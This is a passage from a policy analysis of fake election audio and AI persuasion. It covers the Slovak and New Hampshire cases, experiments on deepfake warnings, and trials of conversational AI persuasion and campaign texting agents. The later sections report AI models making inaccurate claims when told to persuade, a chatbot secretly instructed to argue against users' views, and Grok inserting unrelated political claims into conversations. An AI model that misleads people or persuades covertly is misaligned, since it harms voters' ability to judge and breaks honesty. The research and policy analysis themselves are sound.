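Korean police promised to punish original creators as well as those who first spread a fake. They made 26 referrals in 2026, more than any other country in these cases. The suspects described in the press were fairly easy to find, though. The man in Ulsan advertised himself, and the South Gyeongsang investigation concerned a known campaign and its payments. Officials did not trace an anonymous recording back to the person who made it in any of the published Korean, Brazilian or Indian cases described here.

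## Did fake audio change how people voted?

South Korea's 90-day ban and Brazil's blackout around voting day are based on the assumption that a fake can affect an election. A fake recording can change votes, make people doubt genuine recordings, or hurt the person it imitates. No study appears to have measured a change in votes in a real election. Experiments have measured parts of the other two harms, nearly always with video instead of audio alone.

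### Did the Slovak clip decide the election?

After Robert Fico's Smer won Slovakia's election, commentators asked whether it was the first that deepfakes had swung. The Dial made that claim in its subtitle, although its article says nobody can definitively gauge the effect. The timing made the idea plausible, since the clip appeared two days before the vote and about 30% of voters were still undecided a week before that. Michal Šimečka's Progressive Slovakia also led an exit poll by 23.5% to 21.9%, as The Slovak Spectator reported, but lost by five points.

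The exit poll is the weakest part of this case. People answer exit polls after voting, so any effect the clip had on their votes came before the poll. The gap between the poll and the count was a polling error. *Beyond the deepfake hype* suggests the error arose because distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters. Dohnal (2023), in *Polls by Focus, Ako, NMS and Ipsos were relatively accurare*, reports that the newspaper Sme reached a similar conclusion after comparing the polls with the result.

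Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, had no clear lead before the clip. The polling firm Focus's last survey before it, *Volebne preferencie politickych stran SEPTEMBER II 2023* (2023), had Smer at 18.0% and Progressive Slovakia at 16.6%. Six firms finished polls between 24 and 26 September. Four had Smer ahead, and two had Progressive Slovakia ahead by 0.3 points. On average they gave Progressive Slovakia 18.3%, and it received 18.0%. If the clip had driven away many of its voters, its share should have fallen further, unless late deciders replaced them.

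Smer beat its polling average by about three points. The clip might have led some of its supporters to vote, but supporters refusing to answer pollsters would explain both that gap and the error in the exit polls.

*Beyond the deepfake hype* also explains why Fico's message would have found an audience without a deepfake. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and pro-Kremlin websites had been active since at least 2010. Politicians spread much of the misinformation themselves. A month before the clip, Fico posted a video calling Ukrainian soldiers "pure fascists". The video drew tens of thousands of interactions and coverage in major news outlets.

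Low trust is ambiguous evidence, because it also makes a story about vote-rigging easier to believe. But the people most ready to believe such a story were probably not planning to vote for Šimečka, so convincing them would have lost him few votes.

### How many listeners would have had to switch?

Smer won 681,017 votes and Progressive Slovakia 533,136, a margin of 147,881, according to the official result in Štátna komisia pre voľby's *Zápisnica Štátnej komisie pre voľby a kontrolu financovania politických strán*. Each voter who switched from Progressive Slovakia to Smer would have widened the margin by two votes, so about 73,900 switches would account for all of it.

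AFP's fact-checker counted roughly 130,000 views of the clip on Facebook and Instagram. If each view was a different voter, 57% of them would have had to switch from Šimečka's party to the winning party to account for the margin between the two. If the clip only persuaded Šimečka's supporters to stay at home, each lost vote would change the margin by one instead of two, and more people would have had to stay at home than saw the clip.

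Even 57% is too generous to the claim. About 68.5% of registered voters took part, and about 18% of those backed Progressive Slovakia. If the audience of 130,000 resembled the electorate, it would have included only about 16,000 Progressive Slovakia voters. If all of them had switched to Smer, the margin would have changed by about 32,000 votes. Štefan Harabin and Peter Marček, who spread the clip, probably had even fewer Progressive Slovakia voters among their followers.

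The calculation depends on the size of the audience, which is uncertain in both directions. The International Press Institute (IPI) wrote of only tens of thousands of Facebook users, but no count includes emails, private groups or most of Telegram. The table therefore shows how large the audience would have had to be.

| Share of listeners who switched from Progressive Slovakia to Smer | Listeners needed to produce the margin | As a share of everyone who cast a valid vote |
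|---|---|---|
| 57% | 130,000 | 4% |
| 10% | 739,000 | 25% |
| 5% | 1.48 million | 50% |
| 2% | 3.7 million | More than all of them |

The audio could have reached several times as many people as the known audience, but it is very unlikely to have reached half the electorate within two days without surveys or journalists noticing.

The nationalist Slovak National Party's narrow entry into parliament also mattered, because Fico governed with that party and Hlas. It won ten seats with 5.6% of the vote, about 18,600 votes above the 5% threshold. Without it, Smer and Hlas would have had about 73 of the 150 seats, three short of a majority. If the clip had moved 14% of its known audience to the Slovak National Party, it could have decided who governed. There is no sign that it did, because the party averaged 5.7% in the six final polls and finished slightly lower. But a small effect could have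 mattered more in Slovakia than the gap between Fico and Šimečka suggests.

### Why New Hampshire cannot settle the question

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the fake Biden call on turnout. The three voters who sued had recognised the fake and voted anyway. They are a poor sample, because someone who believed the call would have had less reason to sue. Biden's win doesn't show that the call had no effect, because he could have won while losing some votes to it.

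A researcher might still be able to measure the effect. Steve Kramer ordered about 25,000 calls but only 9,581 went out, so roughly 15,000 numbers on his list may never have received one. If the robocall company left them out for arbitrary reasons, they would make a good comparison group, and a researcher could match both groups to records of who voted. With groups of that size, the study could probably detect a difference in turnout of about two percentage points. If only a third of the people called heard the message, it would have to change their turnout by about six points for the study to detect it.

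### Is a fake voice more persuasive than fake text?

Experts expect fake audio to be nearly as dangerous as fake video. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) surveyed 54 experts, who rated the threat from each format on a seven-point scale. Video averaged 6.19, audio 5.91, images 5.74 and text 5.57. For politics, the uncertainty ranges for video and audio overlapped. These ratings measure experts' fears, and the experimental evidence gives less support for ranking the formats.

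*Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review from May 2025, found only six studies that compared deepfakes with text or photographs. Their results were mixed and showed no clear advantage for deepfakes. An earlier American experiment found that political deepfake videos were no more deceptive than other fake news (WashU, *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*). Generators have improved greatly since then, so the older results may understate what a good fake can do now.

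Few experiments separate the voice from the picture. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) did so with an educational video, which participants saw in its original form, with a synthetic voice, with a synthetic face, or with both. Flaws in the deepfake lowered its credibility. Audio-only fakes have no visual flaws, but findings from an educational video may not apply to a secret recording of a politician.

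Using voices alone, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners thought a clone and the real voice belonged to the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified AI voices about 60% of the time. A clone can therefore pass for its target, which this kind of deception requires. The experiment did not test whether listeners changed their opinion of the speaker. Researchers have measured such changes after conversations with AI systems, but those systems can respond to a voter's objections, unlike a recording.

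### What happens when people know a clip is fake

The disclosure laws in at least 28 American states and the EU's AI Act are based on the assumption that people will disregard a fake once they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested that assumption in three experiments, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*.

The first used a one-minute video of a fictional local official, John Carter, who seemed to have been secretly filmed in a bar admitting he had taken a bribe. Before watching, 75 participants read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Another 100 people, the control group, saw a version in which the noise of a slot machine covered the incriminating words. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from -3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

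The warned group averaged 0.87 and the control group -0.40, a difference of 0.96 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. The 52 warned participants who agreed that the video was fake also averaged 0.87, and more than half of them cited what Carter said in it as a reason to think him guilty. Since the control group had missed only the confession, his words must have caused much of the difference, so fake audio alone might have a similar effect.

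The second experiment compared different warnings.

| What participants saw | Average rating of guilt | Share who judged Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Confession covered by noise | -0.29 | 10% |
| Fake video, no warning | 2.14 | 86% |
| Fake video, general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 62% |
| Fake video, warning about this video | 0.62 | 47% |

Warnings reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Among people who accepted that the video was fake, the effect was smaller this time, at 0.44 standard deviations above the control group. A third experiment, with an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer admitting that she had eaten meat, gave similar results. The warning reduced the share who believed her confession because of the video from 88% to 56%.

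These figures may not apply directly to elections. Carter did not exist, so participants had nothing else to judge him by, whereas voters who heard the Slovak clip already had opinions of Šimečka and could read his denial. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that putting a fake inside a fictional story may have confused participants about what counted as evidence.

For *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) had 1,250 people in Britain read a 399-word account of a fictional hit-and-run accident. About 1,000 of them then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. Warning viewers beforehand lowered their ratings of the politician's guilt, a substantial effect that accounted for about 13% of the variation in those ratings. But warned viewers still rated him guiltier than people who had seen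 no video did. The witness spoke with either a British or an Indian accent, and participants believed the Indian-accented version slightly more, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

These warnings were also better than the ones most voters get. They appeared before the video and applied to all of it, unlike the notice in Ken Paxton's ad. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes research in which people understood "AI Generated" as describing how something was made, but "Deepfake" or "Manipulated" as meaning it was intentionally misleading. By that measure, Meta's "AI info" label is too weak for a forged confession because it doesn't indicate an intent to mislead.

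### Doubting genuine recordings

Warnings can also make people distrust real recordings. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, some participants saw a genuine video of the actor playing Carter. When a warning falsely called it a deepfake, the share who judged him guilty because of it fell from 90% to 66%. In the experiment with the influencer, the same false warning did not significantly change whether people thought the real video was fake. A general warning about deepfakes also lowered guilt ratings among people who saw the real video, though it did not make them significantly more likely to call it fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such general warnings.

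A politician who calls a genuine recording fake is issuing a false warning of this kind. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran the original experiments on whether this works in *The Liar's Dividend*. According to Brookings, they surveyed over 15,000 American adults in five studies between 2020 and 2022, using real scandals that participants either read about or watched. According to Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, the tactic worked on voters of different parties, but less well when there was video of the wrongdoing.

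A newer study suggests that video evidence no longer gives much protection against politicians who falsely call it fake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised, and rated the politician's leadership ability on a seven-point scale. The two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they called the video a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. The type of statement accounted for 22% of the variation in the ratings.

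The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because Schiff and colleagues' video experiments compared denial with saying nothing, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which admits the offence. Part of the gap could therefore come from the harm that confessing does to a politician. In Grohmann and colleagues' study, only about a sixth of denial's advantage came from participants' greater belief that the video was fake. The sample was also small and mostly students, who were judging foreign politicians they did not know.

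None of these results covers a denied audio recording. Denial probably works better for audio than for video, because listeners have no face or setting to check. The Indian minister Palanivel Thiagarajan denied a clip that experts accepted as authentic, but his case cannot show what would have happened without the denial.

The evidence for a loss of trust in the news media is weaker. In the German experiment, reading a false claim that a genuine video was a deepfake did not lower trust in the media. People who thought the video was fake did trust the media less, but they may already have distrusted it.

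### Harm to the person imitated

*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some watched an altered video in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters, or one in which the Dutch Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma seemed to attack immigrants. Participants found the fakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinions of the politicians still dropped. Fact-checks made people believe the videos even less but did not restore the politicians' ratings.

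The damage had largely faded by the end of the week. A fake released months before an election may therefore matter less, but Slovaks voted two days after theirs appeared. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters, whose votes a candidate needs most. The researchers collected these data in 2021 and used voice actors, so a modern voice clone might do more damage. They measured opinions of the politicians, which can change without changing how people vote.

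No comparable measurement exists of how the recording affected Monika Tódová, the journalist in the Slovak clip, because she was not a candidate. Politicians whose corruption she exposed had already threatened her with criminal charges and sent social workers to check how she cared for her children. Marček told her in his post that the police would be coming for her soon. "It sounded like my voice," she told the German newspaper taz, according to IPI.

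## Which of these tools would work against AI that persuades through conversation?

Conversational persuasion means an AI system changing someone's views through dialogue, whether or not it imitates a real person. Unlike the fake Šimečka and Biden audio, such a system can answer a listener's doubts, and it doesn't need anyone else's name or voice to do it. Researchers have measured the effects of conversational persuasion more thoroughly than those of fake audio, though mostly in typed chats.

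### What the trials found

Two large studies appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid.

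In the *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A fourth experiment covered a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. The shifts in Canada and Poland were about 10 points. Americans probably moved less because most already had firm opinions of Trump, but their shifts were still larger than political video ads usually produce.

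Current AI models are more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Forty-three debaters then practised with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but they remained 4.1 points behind.

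The same researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. When participants had a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

| Trial | Who took part | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
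|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 76,977 British adults | 9.4 points on average | 36% to 42% of one model's effect left after a month |
| Lin and colleagues | Voters in the US, Canada and Poland | 1.5 to 3.9 points in the US, about 10 elsewhere | About a third left after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 6,923 people, of whom 2,782 rated their views again | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for humans | 1.9 points for AI and 0.4 for humans after 5 to 10 months |

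### Facts, speed and errors

The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. In the 2025 trials, models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

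Giving the model a participant's views and background added only 0.4 points to its persuasive effect on average. This gives less reason for the common fear of microtargeting, in which a campaign tailors its message to each voter.

Training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. The researchers built a second program to predict which of several possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the model send that one. This method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1-8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model. People can therefore build a persuasive system without a large company's permission.

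Speed explains much of the AI's advantage over people. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

That limit may matter for telephone calls, because a voice agent cannot speak 294 words in a second. None of these trials tested speech. A voice agent might lose some of the advantage of text, or it might gain from a pleasant voice.

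Accuracy often fell as persuasion rose. Across the 2025 trials, 81% of claims were accurate, but accuracy for one version of GPT-4o dropped from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use information. In the most persuasive combinations, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% were inaccurate. A model told to invent facts was no more persuasive. The errors seem to come from making so many claims.

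In Lin's experiments, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute such differences to imbalances in the models' knowledge, which persist even when instructions require truthfulness.

In the 2026 study, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had made things up. Debaters, journalists and opponents can correct a false claim in a public speech, but they don't hear private chats.

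### Paid chats and ordinary use

The participants in these trials were paid to pay attention, and in Lin's experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026), a field experiment, shows how much these conditions matter. The researchers built their own chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in three US states use it for everyday tasks. The political topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

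After four weeks, the researchers split the users at random. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used a normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive chat at the end.

The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks. The single open chat moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In terms of support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret campaign's effect was equivalent to about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open chat's was equivalent to 21 points.

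The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Users who did encounter it usually read a sentence or two about it. They also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly swing an election by adjusting its chatbot's instructions. However, the researchers tested only a restrained instruction, and a company willing to retrain its model might sway voters more. The result is weaker evidence about a campaign's own agent, which contacts voters and raises the subject itself. Such an agent resembles the open chat, except that nobody pays the voter to reply.

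### Campaign agents in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used conversational AI agents in 2026, mostly by text message. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that a person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter answers. Convos, one of the companies selling the service, hoped to work with more than 100 campaigns in 2026 and had reached about half that number by July. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who used the chatbots despite calling himself "personally pretty against AI".

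The best-documented use was in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election that spring. A political group, Defend Our Courts, hired Convos to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the agent messaged voters identified as undecided and introduced itself as "a virtual assistant". According to Deseret News (2026), the campaign contacted more than a million voters and had over 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. Taylor won by a large margin, so the texts are unlikely to have decided the race.

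Roughly one voter in a hundred therefore entered a conversation. Vector Political, another vendor, gave NPR similar figures of 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It also said that 5% to 10% of people respond, which suggests that many replies go no further or that campaigns text the same person several times. Both companies supplied their own figures and have a product to sell.

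Agents that telephone voters came earlier but have spread less. The Nation (2024) described "Ashley", a caller made by the company Civox that spoke more than 20 languages and worked for a congressional candidate named Daniels. Civox's chief executive expected to make more than 100,000 calls a day soon. In March 2024 "Jennifer" called Californians for the Democrat Peter Dixon and introduced itself as "an artificial intelligence volunteer", according to Dawn's *AI bot 'Jennifer' calling California voters for Congress hopeful* (2024). Its makers deliberately gave it a slightly robotic voice.

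Two years later, in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), a Republican operative still described persuasive AI phone calls as something to come. Part of the delay is probably because campaigns need consent to call mobile phones with an AI voice. They may also have found that people hang up.

### What each tool needs

In the fake audio cases, investigators and platforms had a false identity, a telephone network, a public post or a file to work with. The table compares what each tool needs with an agent that discloses that it is an AI, imitates nobody and talks to each voter privately.

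| Tool | What it relied on in the fake-audio cases | Does the disclosed agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Caller ID law | A false number on a telephone network | No, if it displays its own number |
| Consent rules for calls | An artificial voice on a telephone network | Yes for calls to mobiles, but not for text chats |
| Impersonation law | A false identity | No |
| Takedown | A public post | No |
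| Labels | A public post whose viewers may not know it is synthetic | Only in part, since the agent already discloses this |
| Detectors | A file of doubtful origin | No, because its origin is not in doubt |
| Know-your-customer duties | An account with a company | Yes, unless the operator runs the model itself |
| Provider records | Stored records of who did what | Yes, if somebody keeps them |

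Most of the tools would fail because they target deception about who is speaking. Steve Kramer, for example, was fined for calls that displayed a false phone number. The law behind that fine would not apply to a campaign that displays its own number and identifies its agent, even if every claim in the conversation is wrong.

Takedown fails because there is no post for a platform to delete. Meta's method of keeping a reference copy and searching for duplicates also fails, because each conversation is different. Detecting a synthetic voice only confirms what the agent said in its opening sentence.

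Consent rules work better because a voter who has not agreed to a call can object to it even if the AI agent is honest. But the rules apply only to voice, so a campaign can avoid them by sending texts, and the evidence of persuasion is strongest for text.

The clean case in the table is also somewhat oversimplified. NPR found that companies train some agents to sound like the candidate in text messages, with the candidate's approval. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win does outreach for progressive groups, warned that people can lead a chatbot to write "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice. Impersonation law does not help there either, because the candidate approved the imitation.

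### An agent with 100,000 voters

Suppose a political group wants its agent to hold 100,000 private conversations to support a candidate. The agent opens each one by disclosing that it is an AI and naming the group. At the rate of one conversation per hundred texts, the group would have to send about ten million texts.

| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the voters | Campaigns can use voter files; no general federal privacy law | Data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive and usually requires explicit consent or a specific legal basis |
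| Building the agent | No federal duty; the AI company's terms apply | The AI Act classes it as high-risk |
| Sending the first text | Consent mainly if the equipment dials random or sequential numbers; carriers require registration | National rules on unsolicited messages; political advertising must name its sponsor |
| Calling by voice instead | Consent for mobiles; looser rules for landlines | Consent for automated calls where national law treats campaigning as marketing |
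| Opening the conversation | Some states require disclosure of AI | The AI Act requires the maker to build in a notice |
| Making a false claim | Mostly protected, apart from lies about voting procedures, intimidation and fraud | National law on defamation and elections; an AI Act ban on harmful manipulation |
| Investigating afterwards | Subpoenas, but no general duty to keep transcripts | High-risk systems must keep logs |

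AI that persuades by text message faces few legal obstacles in the United States. The TCPA treats texts as calls, but the Supreme Court's narrow definition of an autodialer excludes most texts sent to a list of chosen voters. The main check comes from mobile carriers, which require organisations to register before sending bulk texts and political senders to verify their identity. This is effectively a know-your-customer duty enforced by private companies.

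The voice version is harder to run lawfully because the group would need consent from each mobile user unless the FCC grants the Club for Growth's petition. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) notes that the proposed waiver would limit the number of calls and let recipients opt out, which would reduce nuisance but would not affect what the agent argues.

Campaign finance law also has a gap here. A federal political committee must state who paid for a telephone bank, which the rules define as more than 500 identical or substantially similar calls within 30 days. Calls count as similar when they follow the same template with minor changes. Calls by an AI agent that builds each conversation around the voter's answers might not fit that definition, even though they all serve one purpose.

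California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in their first message that they are using a virtual assistant, according to NPR, and New Jersey was considering a rule for election information. The group in the example already complies.

The European Union has more rules, but some do not apply yet. The AI Act classes systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, but not software that only helps to organise a campaign. Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, provide for human oversight and record the system's operation, and operators will have to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the agreement that set a new date for marking synthetic audio also postponed them to December 2027. Until then, the group would mainly have to tell people that they are talking to a machine, under Article 50, and follow data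 protection and advertising rules.

The Act also bans AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A nine-minute chat full of arguments, some of them wrong, would probably not fall under this ban, because regulators would have to show significant harm from one person's changed opinion or from thousands of small changes added together.

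If the group persuaded 2% of the 100,000 voters to switch candidates, those 2,000 people would move the margin by 4,000 votes. The 2% is an assumption, not a measured figure. If only a third of the effect lasted a month, the margin would move by about 1,300 votes.

Such an effort would have to cover a large state. A US House district has roughly 760,000 residents, so texting all of them would start about 7,600 conversations and, on the same assumption, persuade about 150 voters. That is enough only in a very close race, such as the 2024 California House contest decided by 187 votes.

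### Disclosure, audits, logs and limits

**Disclosure** is the cheapest proposal and the most common in law, but it would do little to make the AI less persuasive. Participants in the open trials knew they were talking to AI and still changed their minds, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its effect. Disclosure does let people decide whether to keep talking to the AI.

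Telling voters who sponsors a chatbot may be more useful than telling them it is AI. Velez and colleagues point to research in which chatbots persuaded less when people perceived them as politically biased, and voters have good reason to perceive bias if they are told the chatbot works for a candidate. The disclosure should therefore identify both the sponsor and the AI, and come at the start. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told NPR that campaigns should reveal immediately that voters are talking to persuasive bots, though he thought it unethical to use generative AI to talk to voters at all.

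American courts would probably accept a law requiring a short notice that the speaker is an AI. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that forced professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of donations they passed on to charities, but it said a state could require them to disclose that they were professionals. "This is an AI working for the Smith campaign" is close to the disclosure the Court allowed. It is also easier to defend than the parody labels Judge Mendez rejected, because it doesn't spoil a joke or interrupt an argument.

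**Audits of persuasive ability** would test a system on volunteers before or after release, much as these trials did. They would show whether new models persuade better, but they are expensive, and the results depend on the instructions and extra training the user adds. An audit of Llama 3.1-8B as published would have missed how persuasive the researchers later made it.

Auditing general chatbots for hidden bias is more practical. Velez and colleagues propose that outsiders regularly send the same questions and check whether the replies become more political. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, and users noticed without an audit. Regular tests might catch subtler changes. They would not help with a campaign's own agent, because its bias is already known.

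**Logs** would provide evidence of what was said in private conversations, which is otherwise missing. Voice Broadcasting must now check recordings beforehand, but nobody can do that with live dialogue. Listening to 100,000 nine-minute conversations would take 15,000 hours, while a random sample of 1,000 would take 150. If one conversation in a hundred gave a wrong polling date, the sample would almost certainly include several that did.

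Software could check many more claims than people could. In the 2025 trials, an AI with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and on a subset its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Such ratings are good enough to select conversations for a person to read, but not to impose a penalty.

Conversation logs contain the political opinions of thousands of identifiable voters. A government could misuse them, and so could the campaign, which already collects them. NPR reports that the companies use the conversations to learn what voters want and to shape later messages. A workable rule would require the operator to keep the transcripts, store them separately from telephone numbers, and release them only under a court order or to an independent auditor.

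**Limits on campaign use** go furthest. Brazil's electoral court has taken a moderate approach since 2024, allowing campaigns to use labelled chatbots but not to simulate a conversation with a candidate or any other real person. A complete ban on AI persuasion would be very hard to defend in the United States, where a campaign's arguments are protected speech whether a volunteer or a machine delivers them. Rules on the method of contact are easier to defend. When political consultants challenged the ban on robocalls to mobile phones in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court removed an exception for government debt collectors but left the ban in place.

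### Is the harm large enough to justify rules?

Sceptics' best argument rests on Velez's result. If eight weeks of covert persuasion has an effect of about one percentage point and a persuasive chat loses most of its effect within months, regulators may be preparing for a problem that barely exists. Campaign ads also have small effects, and no country bans them for that reason.

The answer depends on the system, because the field experiment tested a chatbot that waited for an opening, while a campaign agent can start the conversation itself, even in the last week of a campaign, when little of the effect has time to fade. But only about one text in a hundred leads to a conversation. Response rates matter more here than the models' skill, and they could change if voters begin to bring political questions to an assistant they already trust. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5%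 of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

The present evidence justifies requiring disclosure and record-keeping, but not bans. These rules would burden an honest campaign little, and the records would show whether real conversations change as many minds as the trials did. The accuracy findings support the same rules regardless of any effect on voters' choices, since a campaign that gives 20,000 people a wrong voting deadline has done harm even if it changes nobody's mind.

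Operators who break the rules are harder to deal with. A campaign that discloses its AI agent competes with one that passes its agent off as a volunteer, and no AI company can suspend an operator who runs an open model on their own computer. Companies that supply AI commercially have more control. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, the candidate who had employed Kramer, even though the site disclosed that it was a bot.

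An operator still has to reach voters, and texts and calls pass through companies that know their customers, as in Kramer's case. Duties on carriers and texting companies would catch many people who ignore the rules for AI. They would miss a foreign group that talks to voters through fake social media accounts, but investigators could still track the group by those accounts, as Microsoft did with Storm-1376.
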